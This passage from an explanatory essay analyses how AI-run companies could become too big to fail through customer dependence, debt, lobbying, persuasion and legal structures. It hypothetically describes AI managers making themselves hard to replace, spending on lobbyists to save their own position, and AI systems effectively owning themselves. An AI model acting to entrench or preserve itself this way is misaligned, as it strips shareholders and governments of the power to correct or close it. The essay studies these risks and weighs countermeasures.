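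Fewer workers also means fewer voters who would miss the company. But its suppliers may still employ many people, as carmakers' suppliers did in 2009. The first AI-run businesses may also employ more people than the term suggests. At the Stockholm café, the AI manager directed human baristas who made the coffee.

Taxes could partly replace jobs as a source of influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI to an oil state, which depends less on its citizens and so has less reason to listen to them. Any finance minister would listen to a company with 50 workers that paid $300 million a year in tax. But a company about to fail usually has no profits to tax, so tax payments are more likely to help a successful company resist new rules than to get a failing one rescued.

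### Dependence on the service

A company with few workers can still have many customers who can't do without it. Suppose an AI-run company schedules deliveries of medicines to hospitals, and each day without its service causes $5 million of damage. If a rescue costs $100 million, the government should rescue the company when a replacement would take more than 20 days to start, and let it fail otherwise.

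The length of the interruption therefore matters as much as the size of the company. This gives the company a reason to make itself hard to replace, for example by keeping hospital records in a format that only its own software can read. Hendrycks's example of the system that is hard to switch off works the same way. This can happen even if the company's AI manager doesn't want to survive, because if hospitals drop the suppliers that are easy to replace, only the others will remain.

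A position like this can still be lost. Hendrycks describes how Microsoft made its Internet Explorer browser hard to avoid by requiring it for certain websites and preventing users from removing it. People eventually left anyway because it was slow and failed to display many pages, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. It still lasted more than 25 years, longer than most firms do.

### Debts to banks and pension funds

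Debt can also make a failure more damaging. If an AI-run company owes $10 billion and its lenders would recover 40% in bankruptcy, they stand to lose $6 billion. Few politicians will mind if the lenders are hedge funds, but many will if they are pension funds in a dozen congressional districts. A company that borrows from pension funds because they charge the lowest interest may gain this political protection without intending to.

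This does not require AI, and the heavy borrowing for data centers is already an example. AI adds the chance that many companies will make the same mistake at once. If 200 companies use copies of one AI manager, they may all borrow too much in the same year. A government that would let one of them fail might have to rescue the group, just as it might rescue two firms in trouble in the same month. An AI system that spreads to many companies could therefore become too big to fail even if every company using it is small.

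A government can protect pension holders without saving the company that owes them money, as Casar's resolution proposes for AI companies. If lenders expected that, they would still lend too cheaply, but the cheap loan would be the company's only added protection.

### Lobbying by language models

An early study showed that a language model could do some of a lobbyist's routine work. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) gave an OpenAI model summaries of bills in the US Congress and descriptions of companies. The model labelled each bill as relevant or irrelevant to a company, with an explanation and a confidence level. For each bill it labelled relevant, it drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor to change it.

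Nay checked these judgments against hundreds of known answers. The model beat the rule of calling every bill irrelevant, while an OpenAI model from earlier in 2022 had done worse than the rule. Current models are far more capable, so reading bills and drafting letters are no longer much of an obstacle. Nay did not test whether the letters persuaded anyone.

Cheaper drafting would let smaller companies afford to lobby. In the earlier example, a political connection that cost $1 million a year was worth the money only for companies with sales above $200 million. If AI cut the cost to $100,000, the threshold would fall to $20 million. But officials would still have limited time for meetings. If ten times as many companies ask for one, letters will matter less and personal access will matter more. Access is also the part of lobbying whose cost AI reduces least.

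Public consultations are easier to flood, and companies have done it without modern AI. In 2017, US regulators received about 22 million comments on internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that most were fake and that broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them. The regulators repealed the rules, but they had planned to anyway, so the fake comments may have changed nothing.

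Language models could make such campaigns harder to spot by writing every comment differently. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that wealthy groups could use swarms of AI agents to overwhelm consultations. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) adds that these groups could pay for better systems than ordinary citizens have and look for weaknesses in the AI tools agencies use to handle comments. It also says the companies that build and maintain those tools might gain influence over the agencies. Such a company would have less need to lobby, and the agency would find it hard to let the company fail.

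### Persuading the public

A company can also influence officials through voters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and found that conversations with the models changed people's political opinions. Training a model to be persuasive strengthened the effect by up to 51%, much more than tailoring the arguments to each person did. The more persuasive models also tended to make more false claims.

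The participants had agreed to talk about politics with a chatbot, which most voters won't do for long. But a company that owns a popular assistant wouldn't need to start a political conversation. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the owner of a cheap, widely used model could sway its users without their noticing, and that rich people may fund models as political investments, as they have with newspapers. The danger is greatest if one company dominates. Where people use several assistants, a slant in one is easier to notice and has less effect on an election.

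### Hired officials

An AI-run company can pay a former official as easily as any other company. In Italy, it could also employ a serving councilor. The café's AI manager has already hired staff and dealt with a permit office, so current systems can take these steps. But the company may get less for its money. A politician's friendship with a factory owner can rest on decades of shared history, which an AI manager doesn't have. Some politicians would also be embarrassed to work for software.

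Existing lobbying rules would also cover former officials hired by AI-run organizations. Former US senators may not lobby Congress for two years after they leave office, and former House members may not for one year. Companies get around such limits by hiring former officials as advisers who never contact their old colleagues directly. An AI system could make these advisers more useful by turning an hour of their advice into a hundred letters.

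### Legal standing

An AI system has no political rights of its own. Delaware, where most large US companies are registered, requires corporate directors to be human, and Utah and Idaho have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. But a company is a legal person however it makes decisions. It can own property, borrow, sue and hire lobbyists. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2021 paper by Leggett, who notes that US corporations have a right to political speech and to fund political activity but lack the moral sense that restrains most people. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, corporations may spend as much as they like on elections, provided they don't give the money directly to federal candidates.

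Human directors may also do little more than approve whatever an AI system recommends, and their company would still be an ordinary company under the law. Wyoming has gone further since 2021 by allowing organizations managed by software to register as limited liability companies.

The rules on lobbying have a gap too. US law defines a lobbyist as an individual who is paid to contact officials and who spends at least a fifth of their work time for a client on lobbying. Software is not an individual, so a company whose AI system wrote to Congress every day might have nothing to report, as long as none of its employees did much lobbying. Congress could close the gap by making companies report what they spend on lobbying software.

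Giving AI systems themselves rights would be a much bigger step. If a court had to treat switching off an AI manager as harm to a person, closing an AI-run company would become far harder. Hendrycks advises against granting AI rights in the next several decades, partly so that people can decide which systems continue.

### Ownership

Most AI-run organizations would have human shareholders, who can replace the manager or close the business. That power protects the public only if the shareholders want to close it. An entrenched company may be very profitable, which gives its owners a strong reason to keep both the company and its protection. A government that owns shares, as it might in the leading AI companies, has a similar reason.

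Owners are a better check on protection that costs the company more than it earns. If an AI manager spent $5 million a year on lobbyists to save its own position, and this earned the company only $2 million, shareholders would lose $3 million a year. A single large owner would probably notice, but 100,000 small shareholders would lose only $30 each and might not bother to look into it.

Kulveit and colleagues also mention that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. The law makes this difficult but perhaps not impossible. A Delaware limited liability company, for example, normally dissolves when it has no members left. A foundation with no shareholders might be easier, although it would still need human trustees.

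### Closing an AI-run organization

Courts can close a company even if its manager objects. An unpaid creditor can ask a court to declare the company bankrupt, and a trustee can then take over the bank accounts and stop paying for the servers. An AI manager without money or computing power can do very little. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, the people in charge disabled every account when the experiment ended. Critch's stories assume a much later stage, when the automated companies are well defended and people can't live without them.

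The work of an AI-run organization may also be easy to hand over. When a conventional company closes, much of its knowledge leaves with its employees. If software does the work, a trustee could sell a copy of the software and its records to another company, which might have it running within days. In the hospital delivery example, cutting the interruption from 40 days to two would reduce the damage from $200 million to $10 million, and a rescue would no longer make sense. Governments already plan for the orderly failure of large banks, and they could ask companies with essential AI systems to keep tested backups that a successor could use.

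But when a handover is easy, closing a company may not get rid of its AI's tendency to seek protection, because a buyer that runs the same software gets the same tendency. The trucking firm with friends at the town hall could go bankrupt, and its AI manager could still spread to ten other firms. Most of the selection would then take place among versions of the software, and counting company closures would miss it. The best place to intervene might be the software company, where a developer could use training records to test whether a new version spends more on influence than the last one.

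### AI on the other side

Officials and citizens can use AI too. An agency could use it to group a million comments by argument, so that a thousand versions of the same letter count as one point. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests checking whether a person or an AI system wrote each comment and weighting it accordingly, without excluding any. Excluding AI-written comments would be unfair to people who need help with writing.

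*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes that AI systems could represent people in lawmaking that affects them but they have no time to follow. *Agentic Inequality* also predicts that wide access to AI agents would help citizens' groups draft proposals and run campaigns. This could weaken the advantage that Stigler and Olson attributed to small, organized groups. If an AI agent could object for 10 cents to the rule that cost each household $4 a year, all 50 million households could object for $5 million, half the cost of the producers' campaign.

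Even when an objection costs only 10 cents, a household is better off keeping the money, because one more objection among millions changes almost nothing. Citizens' agents would therefore probably have to work by default, as part of a service people already use. The company that provides the service might then decide which rules the agents oppose.

### Rules that limit protection

Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems' ownership of assets, and heavier taxes on revenue from AI. They also want researchers to track AI's involvement in lobbying. They expect such limits to work only for a time, because the more profit a rule makes companies forgo, the more they gain by getting around it. Countries with strict rules could also lose business to others, as they do in Critch's story.

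The rules could themselves protect entrenched firms. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that industries are especially likely to capture their regulators when technology changes fast, when companies know far more than officials, and when a few companies hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions. A license that only the largest AI-run companies could afford would keep out the newcomers who, in the model, stop entrenched firms from taking over.

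Rules that make failure easier carry less of this risk than rules that make entry harder, and they would not have to remove all protection. In the example with 3% and 7% exit rates, selection favors entrenched firms only while their exit rate stays below 5%. Tested backups, lobbying reports that cover software, and a bankruptcy process that keeps the service running might be enough to raise that rate above 5%.
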